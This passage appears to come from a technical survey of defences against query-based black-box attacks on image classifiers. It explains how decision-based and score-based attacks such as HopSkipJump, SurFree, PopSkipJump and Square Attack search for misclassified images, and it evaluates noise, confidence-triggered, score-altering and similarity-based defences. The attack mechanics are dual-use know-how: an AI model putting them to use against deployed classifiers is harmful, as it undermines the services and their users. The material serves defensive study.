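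Bickford Smith and colleagues would drop the aleatoric and epistemic categories and define uncertainty by the decision being made. For a chosen loss function, uncertainty is the expected loss of the best available action. Log loss gives entropy and squared error gives variance. If every wrong label incurs the same loss, uncertainty is one minus the confidence. Confidence is therefore a sensible measure for deciding whether to trust a label, but deciding whether a query belongs to an attack is a different problem with a different loss.

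### Calibrating both kinds together

Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, so it can't correct aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. An ensemble may overestimate aleatoric uncertainty on familiar inputs and underestimate epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar ones. Raising the temperature then makes the first error worse, while lowering it worsens the second.

Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two numbers. Let f₁, …, f_M be the logits of M networks for one input, and f̄ their average. The calibrated prediction is

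p = (1/M) Σₘ softmax([(1 − c₂) f̄ + c₂ fₘ] / c₁)

The constant c₁ is a temperature for each network and mainly adjusts aleatoric uncertainty. The constant c₂ scales the networks' disagreement around their average. With both set to 1, the ensemble is unchanged. The owner tries a grid of values and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on a validation set.

In an example with two networks and two classes, both networks put the first class ahead by 2 logits on a familiar input, for a confidence of 0.88. On an unfamiliar input, one network puts the first class ahead by 4 logits and the other scores the classes equally, so their average confidence is 0.74. With c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 3, confidence on the familiar input rises to 0.92. On the unfamiliar input, the logit gaps become 10 and −5, and average confidence falls to 0.50. A single temperature applied to the averaged prediction would have moved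 both confidences in the same direction.

Heiss and colleagues tested this on ensembles of language models fine-tuned to classify text, and on image classifiers. On text, it reduced log loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. Five networks calibrated this way could outperform fifty with temperature scaling, while using about a tenth of the computation per answer. Fitting the two constants took a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

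They also compared ensembles trained on 10% of the data with ensembles trained on all of it. With fifty networks, the epistemic estimate fell on all six text datasets when the training data increased, while the aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend. The two kinds of uncertainty should behave this way when the extra data come from the same source, so the result supports the defenders. The comparison did not test adding data from elsewhere, as in Young's example.

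An owner who has enough compute for five networks can use JUCAL, which, unlike temperature scaling, can reorder inputs even when there are only two classes. It can therefore change which queries a threshold flags. Heiss and colleagues did not test it on attack queries, and the owner fits c₂ on ordinary validation data, where the networks may disagree for different reasons than they do under attack.

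## Switching on a defence when confidence is low

A decision-based attacker has to keep querying near the decision boundary, so the model has low confidence on many of the attacker's queries. Some defences therefore perturb the model's answers only when its confidence is low.

### Finding the boundary by halving

Suppose an attacker has a photograph of a cat, the source, and wants a nearly identical image that the classifier labels "bird". The attacker takes any photograph that already gets this label, the target, and blends the two pixel by pixel:

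x(k) = (1 − k) · source + k · target

The label is "cat" at k = 0 and "bird" at k = 1, so it changes somewhere in between. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries of this binary search locate the change to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

For example, suppose the logit of "cat" exceeds that of "bird" by 9.6 at the source, and this margin falls linearly to −6.4 at the target. At a fraction k of the way from source to target, the margin is 9.6 − 16k. If the other classes have negligible probability, the boundary lies at k = 0.6 and confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−|margin|)).

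| Query | k | Logit margin | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | +1.60 | cat | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.750 | −2.40 | bird | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.625 | −0.40 | bird | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.563 | +0.60 | cat | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.594 | +0.10 | cat | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.609 | −0.15 | bird | 0.54 |
| 7 | 0.602 | −0.03 | bird | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.598 | +0.04 | cat | 0.51 |
| 9 | 0.600 | +0.01 | cat | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.601 | −0.01 | bird | 0.50 |

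Eight of the ten queries, numbers 3 to 10, have confidence below 0.8, although only about 17% of the line has confidence that low. The position of the boundary hardly affects this result, because by the fourth query the midpoint is within a sixteenth of the line's length of the boundary. With this slope, the logit margin there is at most 1 and the confidence at most 0.73.

Zimmer and colleagues show a real search between a cat image and a bird image. Confidence fell from 0.690 at step 5 to 0.571 at step 8 and 0.441 at step 15, where "bird" led "cat" by 0.001. The final confidence was below 0.5 because the other eight classes shared about 12% of the probability.

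### Moving along the boundary

The first boundary point is usually a visible mixture of two pictures, so the attacker still has to bring it closer to the source. HopSkipJump, the attack introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), does this in rounds. Each round begins with a binary search. The attacker then sends many slightly displaced copies of the boundary point, x + δ₁, x + δ₂ and so on, and scores each one φᵢ = +1 if its label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The sum

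u = Σᵢ φᵢ δᵢ

points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the region of wrong labels. The attacker steps in that direction and starts another binary search towards the source, which usually ends at a closer boundary point.

If all the displaced copies get the same label, u is just a sum of random vectors, so the attacker has to be almost exactly on the boundary before sampling. *HopSkipJumpAttack* acknowledges this as a limitation of every decision-based attack known at the time. It also suggests the basic idea of this defence, that an extra "unknown" class for low-confidence inputs might defeat such attacks.

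*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) describes an attack that uses no queries to estimate a direction. From a boundary point at distance d from the source, the attacker picks a random direction at right angles to the line between the two points, then tries points on a circle that passes through both the boundary point and the source. A point at angle θ on this circle is d · cos θ from the source, so if the label at 20° is still wrong, the distance has fallen by 6%. The attacker tries large angles first, on alternating sides, and gives up on the direction if none gives a wrong label. If one does, a binary search over the angle finds the largest reduction available. This search closes in on the boundary, so it too produces low-confidence queries.

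### The confidence rule

The rule of Zimmer and colleagues has one threshold, τ, and works with any defence D that the owner can apply while answering:

F(x) = f(x) if the confidence of f(x) is at least τ, and f_D(x) otherwise

With τ = 0 the defence never runs, and with τ = 1 it runs on almost every query. The three defences tested were random noise, random cropping and JPEG compression. Random noise returns f(x + νr), where r is a fresh standard normal number for each pixel and ν sets the noise level. Random cropping cuts out part of the image and enlarges it to the original size. JPEG compression discards fine detail and is deterministic. The rule needs no retraining, and only queries with confidence below τ need a second forward pass.

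The defence reduces clean accuracy only slightly because a model that is unsure of an input is often wrong about it anyway. Suppose 6% of ordinary inputs fall below the threshold and a calibrated network's average confidence on them is 0.6, so it gets about 60% of them right. Even if the defence replaced these answers with random guesses among ten classes, clean accuracy would fall by only 0.06 × (0.6 − 0.1), or three percentage points. Adding noise to the answers instead of replacing them reduces accuracy less.

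### How noise misleads the attacker

A binary search never rechecks an earlier answer. In the example, suppose noise changes the answer to query 4 from "cat" to "bird". The attacker then keeps the interval from 0.5 to 0.563, which doesn't contain the boundary. Even if every later answer is correct, the search converges on k = 0.563, where the label without noise is "cat". HopSkipJump displaces its copies by the distance to the source divided by the number of input values (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). The search's error is about 200 times that displacement, so without noise all the copies would be labelled "cat". With noise their labels would vary, but mostly at random rather than according to the displacement.

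*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) measured this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Randomly flipping 5% of the labels raised the median change that HopSkipJump needed from 0.006 to 0.022 on the paper's scale, and flipping 10% raised it to 0.036.

Noise spoils score-based attacks differently. These attacks compare the margin f before and after a small change μu, and the defence adds separate noise to each of the two queries. The attacker therefore sees

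f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the defender's random vectors. Suppose a change lowers the margin from 0.80 to 0.76, while noise moves each answer by a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference then has the wrong sign about 17% of the time. An attack that tries random changes will keep some bad ones and discard some good ones, and an attack that estimates slopes gets an inaccurate slope.

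According to *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), the effect of the defender's noise depends on the ratio of its size to the size of the attacker's change, ν/μ. For attacks that estimate slopes, the paper derives an upper bound on the expected number of queries that grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)². Compared with no noise, noise as large as the attacker's change raises this bound about sixfold, and noise five times as large raises it 65-fold. Equal noise may achieve little in practice, since one standard slope-estimating attack almost never failed when ν and μ were both 0.01. An attacker can also make larger changes to reduce the effect of the noise, but the slope estimates then become less accurate.

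Recent measurements by Javeri and colleagues fit this account. They added noise of size 0.01 to every query and allowed each attack 1,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, the noise reduced Square Attack's success rate from 88% to 25% when the limit was on the overall size of the change, which allowed a typical pixel to change by less than twice the noise. When every pixel could change by five times the noise, the success rate fell only from 99% to 81%. An attack that replaces a few pixels succeeded on 83% of images with the noise and 80% without it. The noise lowered accuracy on clean images by one percentage point.

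### An attack built for noisy answers

PopSkipJump adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers whose answers are partly random. It models the probability of the label "cat" along the blend line as an S-shaped curve. The unknowns are the position of the curve's centre, its steepness, and the share ε of answers that noise flips regardless of position. The attacker starts by treating all values as equally plausible, then repeatedly sends the query expected to reveal most about them and updates the estimates with Bayes' rule. A single wrong answer therefore shifts the estimates slightly instead of discarding half the line. The search stops when more precision would take more queries than it would save in the next stage.

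The attacker then calculates how many displaced copies will give as good a direction as HopSkipJump gets without noise. If the boundary is sharp and the attacker has located it exactly, the formula of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues implies that the number grows by a factor of

1/(1 − 2ε)²

This is 1.2 when noise flips 5% of the labels, 4 at 25%, and 100 at 45%. Noise therefore makes the attack harder but not impossible, unless the answers become completely random.

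The PopSkipJump paper tested its attack against dropout, random input noise and random cropping on 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and concluded that these defences add almost no robustness against decision-based attacks. But Zimmer and colleagues found that noise raised robust accuracy against the same attack. A likely reason is the query budget. PopSkipJump may need a million queries at high noise levels, and Zimmer and colleagues stopped it after 20,000 on the CIFAR datasets. Noise is much more useful to a model owner who can limit the number of queries.

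### Whether an attack must pass through low confidence

Zimmer and colleagues support their rule with two propositions. The first is that a trained network is likely to give ordinary inputs high confidence because, they argue, the training loss is lowest when the network gives the labelled class a probability of 1. This is true only for an input with one possible label. The argument therefore leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, which is present in the customer queries that the rule will disturb.

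In their measurements, 90% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images had confidence above 0.9. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, only 80% had confidence above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would trigger the defence on about one in five correctly classified images. The rule therefore suits a service whose ordinary inputs are easy for the network to classify.

According to the second proposition, confidence is at most one half during the binary search. The proof establishes this only at the boundary. It assumes S-shaped probability curves and shows that the curves for the two classes cross, so they tie somewhere on the line. Earlier queries can have higher confidence, as in the paper's example at steps 5 and 8. The tie may also involve a third class, since the early blends are so distorted that neither "cat" nor "bird" need have the highest probability.

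The number of low-confidence queries depends on how steeply the probabilities change. If the logit margin in the worked example fell a hundred times faster, confidence would be below 0.8 on less than 0.2% of the line, and only the last one or two queries of a ten-step search might fall there. The owner of an overconfident network therefore gets less warning. Zimmer and colleagues calibrated all their models with temperature scaling, though they expect an uncalibrated model to need only a slightly different threshold.

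An attacker may not need to locate the boundary precisely. Zimmer and colleagues write that all existing query-based attacks rely on binary search, whereas *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes this step only to some of them. *ADBA* (2024) describes an attack that compares two directions by querying a point in each, at the same distance from the source. If only one point is misclassified, its direction is better, and the attacker can skip the search for the exact boundary along either. Early in such an attack, the model could have high confidence at both points. The points probably move closer to the boundary later, when the remaining directions are nearly equally good.

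This is a practical concern for the ballot readers described earlier. Acharya and colleagues used three decision-based attacks, including ADBA and SurFree. ADBA and the third attack each reduced the transformer's accuracy to about half. SurFree, which worked under a different distance limit, never succeeded. Zimmer and colleagues published before ADBA appeared, so their results don't cover it.

Score-based attackers have even more freedom, because they can follow the exact probabilities while confidence is above τ and then try to jump across the low-confidence region in one step. Zimmer and colleagues tested the rule only against decision-based attacks, which they consider it best suited to stop.

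### What the tests found

Each test used 100 randomly chosen images that the undefended network classified correctly. The attacks were untargeted and could use up to 20,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 40,000 on ImageNet. The limit on the overall size of the change allowed a typical pixel to move by about 5% of the brightness range. Zimmer and colleagues used PopSkipJump against the two random defences and SurFree against JPEG compression, because randomness easily defeats SurFree.

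The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| Dataset, attack and defence | Undefended | Always on | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PopSkipJump, noise 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.47 | 0.82 / 0.71 | 0.94 / 0.59 (τ = 0.8) |
| CIFAR-100, PopSkipJump, noise 0.05 | 0.60 / 0.15 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.53 / 0.38 (τ = 0.8) |
| ImageNet, PopSkipJump, noise 0.05 | 0.81 / 0.97 | 0.76 / 0.91 | 0.80 / 0.96 (τ = 0.3) |
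| ImageNet, SurFree, JPEG quality 75 | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.80 / 0.82 (τ = 0.3) |

On CIFAR-10, the trigger recovered 12 of the 13 points of clean accuracy lost to constant noise, but lowered robust accuracy by 12 points. An owner who wants to keep clean accuracy at 0.94 could instead add less noise to every query. Constant noise of 0.02 gave a clean accuracy of 0.94 and a robust accuracy of 0.53, which is six points below the trigger's.

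A six-point difference is too small to establish with 100 images. The standard error of a robust accuracy near one half is about five points, and the standard error of the difference between two such accuracies is about seven if their errors are independent. The undefended CIFAR-10 network scored 0.47 against PopSkipJump in one set of runs and 0.41 in another on the same test.

Choosing the best result from many settings makes the problem worse. Zimmer and colleagues report that their best triggered setting raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by eight points over the undefended network, with clean accuracy unchanged at 0.95. About twenty combinations of noise and threshold kept clean accuracy at 0.95, and their robust accuracy averaged 0.48, against 0.47 for the undefended network. If all twenty were equally robust, random error would typically put the best of them about nine points above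 the average. The eight-point gain could therefore be entirely due to chance.

The ImageNet result against SurFree is much stronger. The gain over the undefended network was 21 points, more than three standard errors, and it doesn't depend on choosing a particular level of JPEG compression. At τ = 0.3, robust accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.82 at all seven levels. With compression always on, it ranged from 0.78 at the mildest level to 0.48 at the strongest, and the trigger did better at six of the seven levels.

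Using compression less often can make a model more robust. Compression alone makes the network misclassify some images, and an untargeted attacker needs only a wrong label. The trigger avoids most of these errors by skipping images that the network classifies with high confidence. Zimmer and colleagues give a similar explanation for why robust accuracy on ImageNet falls as the defence becomes stronger and runs more often.

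SurFree's results on the CIFAR datasets are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-100 with JPEG quality 85, robust accuracy was 0.47 at a threshold of 0.6, 0.90 at 0.7, 0.51 at 0.8 and 0.94 at 0.9. Sampling error of five points is too small to explain these jumps, and there is no obvious reason for such small changes in threshold to have such large effects. The attack may have depended heavily on its random starting points. Zimmer and colleagues report gains against SurFree of 34 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100, but these results need to be replicated before an owner relies on the size of the gains.

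On ImageNet, the trigger could not help against PopSkipJump because that attack failed on 97 of 100 images without any defence. This failure rate reflects the attack's budget and distance limit more than the network's robustness, since SurFree succeeded on 39 of 100 images under the same limits.

Adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, did far better than the trigger against PopSkipJump. On CIFAR-10, it reached a robust accuracy of 0.83 at a clean accuracy of 0.91, while the trigger with random cropping reached 0.43 at the same clean accuracy. Random cropping was a weak choice for this comparison, since the trigger had reached 0.62 at a clean accuracy of 0.94 with noise of 0.02 and τ = 0.97, but adversarial training would still lead by about 20 points. Against SurFree, the trigger did better, with a robust accuracy of 0.84 compared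 with 0.76 for adversarial training. The trigger is therefore mainly useful to an owner who lacks the resources to retrain or doesn't want to lose several points of clean accuracy.

### An earlier version with noise on the output

Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, had already used low confidence as a trigger. When confidence was below a threshold θ, they added random noise to the output probabilities rather than the input, so the defence needs no second forward pass. With θ = 0.3 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, it lowered the clean accuracy of ImageNet models by 0.5 to 1.5 points and reduced the success rate of targeted HopSkipJump attacks from 100% to 0%.

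The number of classes probably explains much of that result. Among 1,000 random values with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest is typically about 0.32. If the model's confidence is below 0.3, noise alone will often put some arbitrary class on top. A targeted attacker is looking for one particular label, which will almost never be the one that the noise puts on top.

Untargeted attackers did better because nearly any random label counts as wrong. Aithal and Li therefore counted an untargeted attack as successful only if the change to the image was also small enough. At θ = 0.3, Square Attack still succeeded on 38% of images, and SimBA, which makes one random change at a time, succeeded on 96%. Raising θ to 0.4 reduced these rates to 30% and 0%.

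The sharp drop for SimBA points to a weakness of low thresholds. Confidence at the boundary can be anything up to one half. If two classes tie at 0.35, a threshold of 0.4 switches on the defence but a threshold of 0.3 does not. Only a threshold above one half covers the whole boundary, but on ImageNet a threshold above 0.6 lowered clean accuracy by nearly five points. The threshold of 0.3 that worked for Zimmer and colleagues also leaves part of the boundary undefended. SurFree may have fallen into the defended region anyway, since an untargeted search starts from a heavily distorted image for which the probability is probably spread over many classes.

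These tests used only 100 ImageNet images. The adaptive attackers changed their query budget or step size but did not average the answers to repeated queries, the obvious way to counter random noise. Javeri and colleagues later included the method in their comparison as noise on the logits, without mentioning a confidence threshold, so their results for it don't measure the effect of the threshold.

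### Which uncertainty the trigger measures

Both defences use the confidence of a single network, which is a proxy for aleatoric uncertainty and not a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Low confidence becomes a less accurate proxy for aleatoric uncertainty as an attack proceeds. An even blend of a cat and a bird is ambiguous to people too, so low confidence is a reasonable estimate of its aleatoric uncertainty. After several rounds, the attacker's image looks like an ordinary cat, and confidence is low only because the network overestimates the ambiguity. The trigger works throughout the attack because it responds to the network's decision boundary, whether or not people would find the image ambiguous. Measurements of mutual information would be needed to tell whether disagreement between networks also rises on blended images.

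For the same reason, the trigger can't separate attackers from customers with difficult inputs. The model can have a confidence of 0.55 on both a half-filled ballot bubble and a query from a boundary search, and the rule disturbs both answers. The customer may get different labels for the same scan on different days. Inconsistent labels are tolerable for tagging holiday photographs, but a ballot reader should send such a scan to a person.

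The trigger also does nothing about adversarial examples that the network misclassifies with high confidence. An attacker who creates one on a copy of the model can submit it once and get a normal answer. The trigger makes it harder to search for these examples through the interface, but it doesn't correct the network's mistakes on them.

Searches of preprints found no defence against query-based attacks that is explicitly designed to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, and no direct successor from 2025 or 2026 to the trigger of Zimmer and colleagues. Recent work on score-based attacks includes *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which targets attackers who adapt to a defence, and the method of Javeri and colleagues, which alters the returned probabilities on every query and so needs no confidence threshold. In the work found, the other estimators of aleatoric uncertainty, such as expected entropy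 and learned noise, have therefore not been tested as triggers. Averaging over perturbed copies looks the most promising of them because it is sensitive to nearby boundaries.

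## What the owner does when a query looks suspicious

The owner can add noise to low-confidence answers, refuse to answer, return only the label, or alter the scores while keeping the label. The owner can also wait until an account has sent many suspicious queries and then act on the account.

| Response | What the attacker still learns | What an honest user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the query | That the input crossed the detector's threshold | The whole answer |
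| Return only the label | The label, which is enough for a decision-based attack | The confidence |
| Alter the scores, keep the label | The label, plus misleading scores | An accurate confidence |
| Act on the account | Roughly what the owner tolerates | Access to the service |

Which response makes sense depends largely on how often the detector is wrong about honest users.

### Most flagged queries are honest

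The earlier service receives 1,000,000 queries a day, 1,000 of them hostile. With a weaker detector that catches 67% of hostile queries at a false positive rate of 10%, it would flag about 670 hostile queries and 99,900 honest ones a day, so only about one flag in 150 would be correct.

Refusing all flagged queries is worthwhile only if blocking a hostile query is worth at least 149 times as much as answering an honest one. Human review would also be expensive, since at a minute per query it would take about 210 people working eight-hour days. Refusal may not slow the attacker much. If refusals were random, an attacker could resubmit slightly changed queries until one got through. This would take three attempts on average, so a 10,000-query attack would need about 30,000 queries.

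A milder response than refusal harms honest users less. Refusing every flagged query turns away 99,900 honest ones a day. If the owner instead adds noise to flagged queries and this changes the label on 5% of the honest ones, about 5,000 a day get a different label. The owner can also alter only the scores, which leaves every label unchanged.

The owner can also combine flags from the same account. One flag multiplies the odds that a query is hostile by 6.7, which isn't much when the odds start at 1 to 999, but several flags together can be strong evidence. Suppose the hostile queries come from 50 accounts sending 20 each, honest customers also send 20 each, and flags are independent. A rule that acts on accounts with at least eight flags would catch 99.7% of the 50 hostile accounts, along with 0.04% of the 49,950 honest ones, or about 21. About seven in ten alarms would then be correct,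 with no change to the detector itself.

Both assumptions can fail. If an attacker sends one query from each of 1,000 accounts, the owner has nothing to pool. Flags on honest accounts are also not independent, because a customer with a bad scanner sends one unclear image after another. Suppose the detector flags 60% of queries from 1% of honest accounts, while the overall false positive rate stays at 10%. The rule then flags about 500 honest accounts, and only one flagged account in eleven is hostile.

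*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes a defence called boundary detection, which flags an account when the two highest class probabilities are nearly equal on many of its queries. The gap between these probabilities comes from a single network, so it is a proxy for aleatoric uncertainty. The paper criticises this defence because an attacker who can already submit queries near the decision boundary is probably close to succeeding.

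### What a refusal reveals

A refusal also gives the attacker information. In the earlier example of a search between a cat and a bird, the logit margin was 9.6 − 16k at a fraction k of the way along the line. If the owner refuses whenever confidence is below 0.8, it refuses queries from k = 0.513 to k = 0.687. The attacker can find both ends of this range by binary search, and the decision boundary is at their midpoint, 0.600. The midpoint is exact here because there are two classes and the margin falls linearly. When those conditions don't hold, the two ends still show roughly where the boundary lies.

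On this line, refusal forces the attacker to change the image 14% more. The attack succeeds only if the model answers "bird", and the nearest point where it does so moves from 0.600 to 0.687. But the attacker can continue searching along the edge of the refusal zone, where the response switches between "bird" and a refusal as sharply as it would between "bird" and "cat".

Withholding the score only on low-confidence queries has the same flaw, since an attacker can infer from a missing score that confidence is below the threshold. Returning only labels to everyone avoids this and prevents score-based attacks. But customers need scores to know when a prediction is likely to be wrong, as Chen, Huang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022).

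Attackers can also use rejections and bans to learn what a detector tolerates, as Feng, Fawaz and colleagues showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) quantifies how much bans reveal about an early detector, which bans accounts whose queries are too similar to one another. An attacker using the best strategy sends about 68 queries per account and gains about 5.6 bits of information about the detector from each ban. If the owner delays each ban until the account's query count reaches the next power of two, and no account sends more than about a million queries, each ban reveals at most 4.4 bits. However, a direct attack might then need only half as many fake accounts.

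### Altering the scores and keeping the label

Score-altering defences need no uncertainty estimate. The owner applies them to every query, so an attacker has no trigger to detect and honest users still receive labels. These defences have little or no effect on decision-based attacks.

The method of Chen and colleagues is the model for later ones. It works on the logit margin L, which an attacker tries to push below zero. The method divides the possible values of L into intervals, 6 units wide by default, and reverses the trend inside each. In the simpler, linear version, an interval with centre c turns a true margin of L into a reported margin of

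2c − L

For margins between 0 and 6, the method reports the true margin reflected around the centre, 3. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees the reported margin rise from 1 to 2 and discards the change. The method then searches for logits that give the reported margin while keeping the confidence close to its temperature-scaled value. This search added about 14% to the computing time and reduced the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 3.5% to 2.5%.

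In that test, 2,500 queries of Square Attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 95% to 0.1%. Accuracy was 81% with the defence, compared with 67% for an adversarially trained network. The linear version has a weakness, because an attacker who knows about it can look for changes that *raise* the reported margin. So Chen and colleagues also designed a version with a smooth wave in place of the sharp reversals.

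The wave version failed against an attack that alternates between lowering and raising the reported margin, switching each time progress stalls. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, found that this strategy increased Square Attack's success rate from 46% to 81%, although successful attacks needed an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115.

*Dashed Line Defense*, from February 2026, is designed to mislead attackers in both directions. It also uses intervals of width 6, but cuts each one into 50 thin slices that alternate between two rules. If b is the bottom of the interval and r is the distance of L above it, the reported margin is

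b + 1.8 + 0.7r in one slice, and b + 1.8 − 0.3r in the next

As the true margin falls from 4.1 to 4.0, 3.9 and 3.8, the reported margin changes from 4.67 to 0.60, 4.53 and 0.66. An attacker who has reached 4.0 and sees 0.60 will reject the next two images, although both are better. Trying to raise the reported margin instead wouldn't reliably help the attacker, because as the true margin falls, the reported margin falls under one rule and rises under the other.

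The tests ran ordinary Square Attack and three adaptive variants against three networks, using 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. Robust accuracy against the most damaging variant was 61%, 66% and 81% for the three networks. It was 37%, 42% and 56% with the wave version of the 2022 method, and 53%, 54% and 73% with the stronger of two levels of random input noise.

A better adaptive attack might do considerably more damage than these worst cases show. The variant that did best against *Dashed Line Defense*, which sometimes accepts a worse image to escape a trap, is weak even against undefended networks. It left their robust accuracy at 58%, 62% and 78%, whereas ordinary Square Attack left it at 2%, 3% and 15%.

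The method that Javeri and colleagues published in October 2026, Gradient Confusion, controls the slope that the attacker infers. Let f again be the true margin, f̃ the margin computed from the returned probabilities, and y and ỹ the true and returned probabilities. The method tries to solve

minimise ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩ subject to ‖y − ỹ‖₁ ≤ 0.5

Ideally, the slope the attacker sees would point the opposite way from the true one. The measured deviations were smaller, averaging 25–28° on ten CIFAR-10 images and often around 50° on ten ImageNet images. In theory, when the deviation is θ degrees, an attacker taking small random steps misjudges at least about θ/180 of them, which is 15% at 27° and 28% at 50°. These errors accumulate over an attack.

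The same theory gives a reason to alter scores for all queries, not just uncertain ones. If the owner altered a random half of the answers, the guaranteed error rate would fall to a quarter, because reliably misleading a comparison requires altering both answers. An uncertainty trigger doesn't choose queries at random, but it would leave scores unaltered in the early, high-confidence part of a score-based attack.

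Random Logit Scaling is much simpler. For each query, Dashtbani and colleagues draw a random number m, for example between 0.5 and 10, and multiply all the logits by it. With logits of 2 and 0, the true confidence is 0.88, but the returned confidence is 0.73 when m = 0.5 and 0.99995 when m = 5. As with temperature scaling, the label never changes. The attacker can't tell whether a score moved because the image changed or because m changed.

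On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Square Attack succeeded 69% of the time against this range and 53% of the time when m ran from 0.5 to 1,000. The paper also reports 60% and 43% on a random sample of 1,000 images, for what appears to be the same test. Sampling error is too small to explain the differences between the full set and the sample.

The wider range provides protection by making the scores nearly useless, because almost every m is then large enough to push the confidence to 1. This fits the calibration error, which is 4.48% with the wider range. The network is wrong on 4.47% of test images, so the calibration error would be 4.47% if every answer came with 100% confidence. An owner willing to accept such scores could simply return labels without them.

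An attacker may also be able to cancel the random factor. With at least three classes, the quantity

log(p₁/p₂) / log(p₁/p₃)

doesn't depend on m, so an attacker could follow it instead of the margin unless rounding hides the smaller probabilities. The adaptive attack that Dashtbani and colleagues used averages repeated answers to the same query. Averaging ten answers per step increased its success rate against the narrower range from 40% to 55%.

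Javeri and colleagues compared three of these defences under the same limits as random noise. The noise had cut Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99% to 81%.

| Defence | Square Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Success of the better of two adaptive attacks, ImageNet | Average distance between true and returned probabilities, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, wave version | 43% | 41% | 0.28 |
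| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 47% | 36% | 0.33 |
| Gradient Confusion | 31% | 30% | 0.58 |

Gradient Confusion gives the best protection here but the least accurate scores. Its average distance of 0.58 exceeds the method's nominal limit of 0.5. The distance adds up the changes to all the probabilities, so 0.58 means that 0.29 of the total probability has moved between classes. For example, a customer might see a confidence of 0.61 where the network had computed 0.90.

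On the same ImageNet network, ordinary Square Attack succeeded against Gradient Confusion 34% of the time, more often than either adaptive attack, so the adaptive results don't show the defence's worst case. One of the adaptive attacks averages ten answers per step, but Gradient Confusion is deterministic, so all ten are identical and nine of the queries are wasted.

These defences suit an owner whose customers use only the label, but not one whose customers rely on the confidence to decide when to check a prediction. The owner can still compute any of the uncertainty signals from the true probabilities.

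### Comparing a query with earlier ones

Other detectors look for queries that resemble earlier ones instead of using the model's uncertainty. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) first rounds the pixel values so that tiny changes disappear. It then slides a window along the image, computes a one-way hash of the values in the window at each position, and keeps the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order as the image's fingerprint. A small CIFAR-10 image yields 3,053 hashes in total. Blacklight flags a query if its fingerprint shares enough hashes with any stored one.

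The store covers all accounts, so spreading an attack over many of them doesn't hide it. Blacklight also works against decision-based attacks, which altering the scores can't stop. On traffic signs, it flagged 98.7% of the queries in one score-based attack, so about one in 77 got an answer, whereas the detector in the base-rate example would have answered one in three.

Li and colleagues considered banning accounts or returning misleading answers, but chose to reject each flagged query instead. They argue that attackers can easily open new accounts and that an honest user who is wrongly flagged loses only one answer. That reasoning works for a detector that rarely flags honest queries, but not for an uncertainty signal with a false positive rate of 10%.

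A defence doesn't always need to flag nearly all of an attack's queries to stop it. Blacklight flagged only 62–64% of the queries in Boundary Attack, a decision-based method, on handwritten digits and traffic signs, but rejecting those queries made every attack fail. The rejected queries were probably mostly the late, nearly identical ones that the attack needs. An uncertainty trigger would also refuse mostly queries near the decision boundary, so the estimate of three attempts per answer may understate its effect.

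Similarity detectors also mistake honest users for attackers. *Query Provenance Analysis* points out that harmless queries can be unexpectedly alike, so comparing queries only in pairs produces false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* found that, in one test, Blacklight flagged every harmless sequence of highly similar images, including stills from a fixed security camera.

The paper's remedy is a second check on the model's scores. For each group of similar queries, the check takes the class predicted for the first query, tracks that class's probability across the group, and tests whether successive values are correlated. They should be correlated in an attack, because each query depends on earlier answers. With this check, the detector caught attacks about as well as Blacklight and flagged none of 300 harmless sequences. But a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sequences would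 still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of 300, and 1% of 50,000 honest accounts is 500 people. Harmless queries might also produce correlated scores if, for example, they come from a camera filming an approaching car.

Detectors that act on accounts can at least make an attack harder. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that one detector of model copying could force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to steal one model. Creating that many accounts is difficult if each needs a verified identity, but easy if each needs only an email address.

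### Honest users with ambiguous inputs

A false positive rate is an average over all honest users, but with an aleatoric trigger, the false alarms fall mainly on people whose inputs are ambiguous. A voter with a tremor may leave marks that cross the edge of the ballot bubble, and a customer with an old phone may send blurred photographs.

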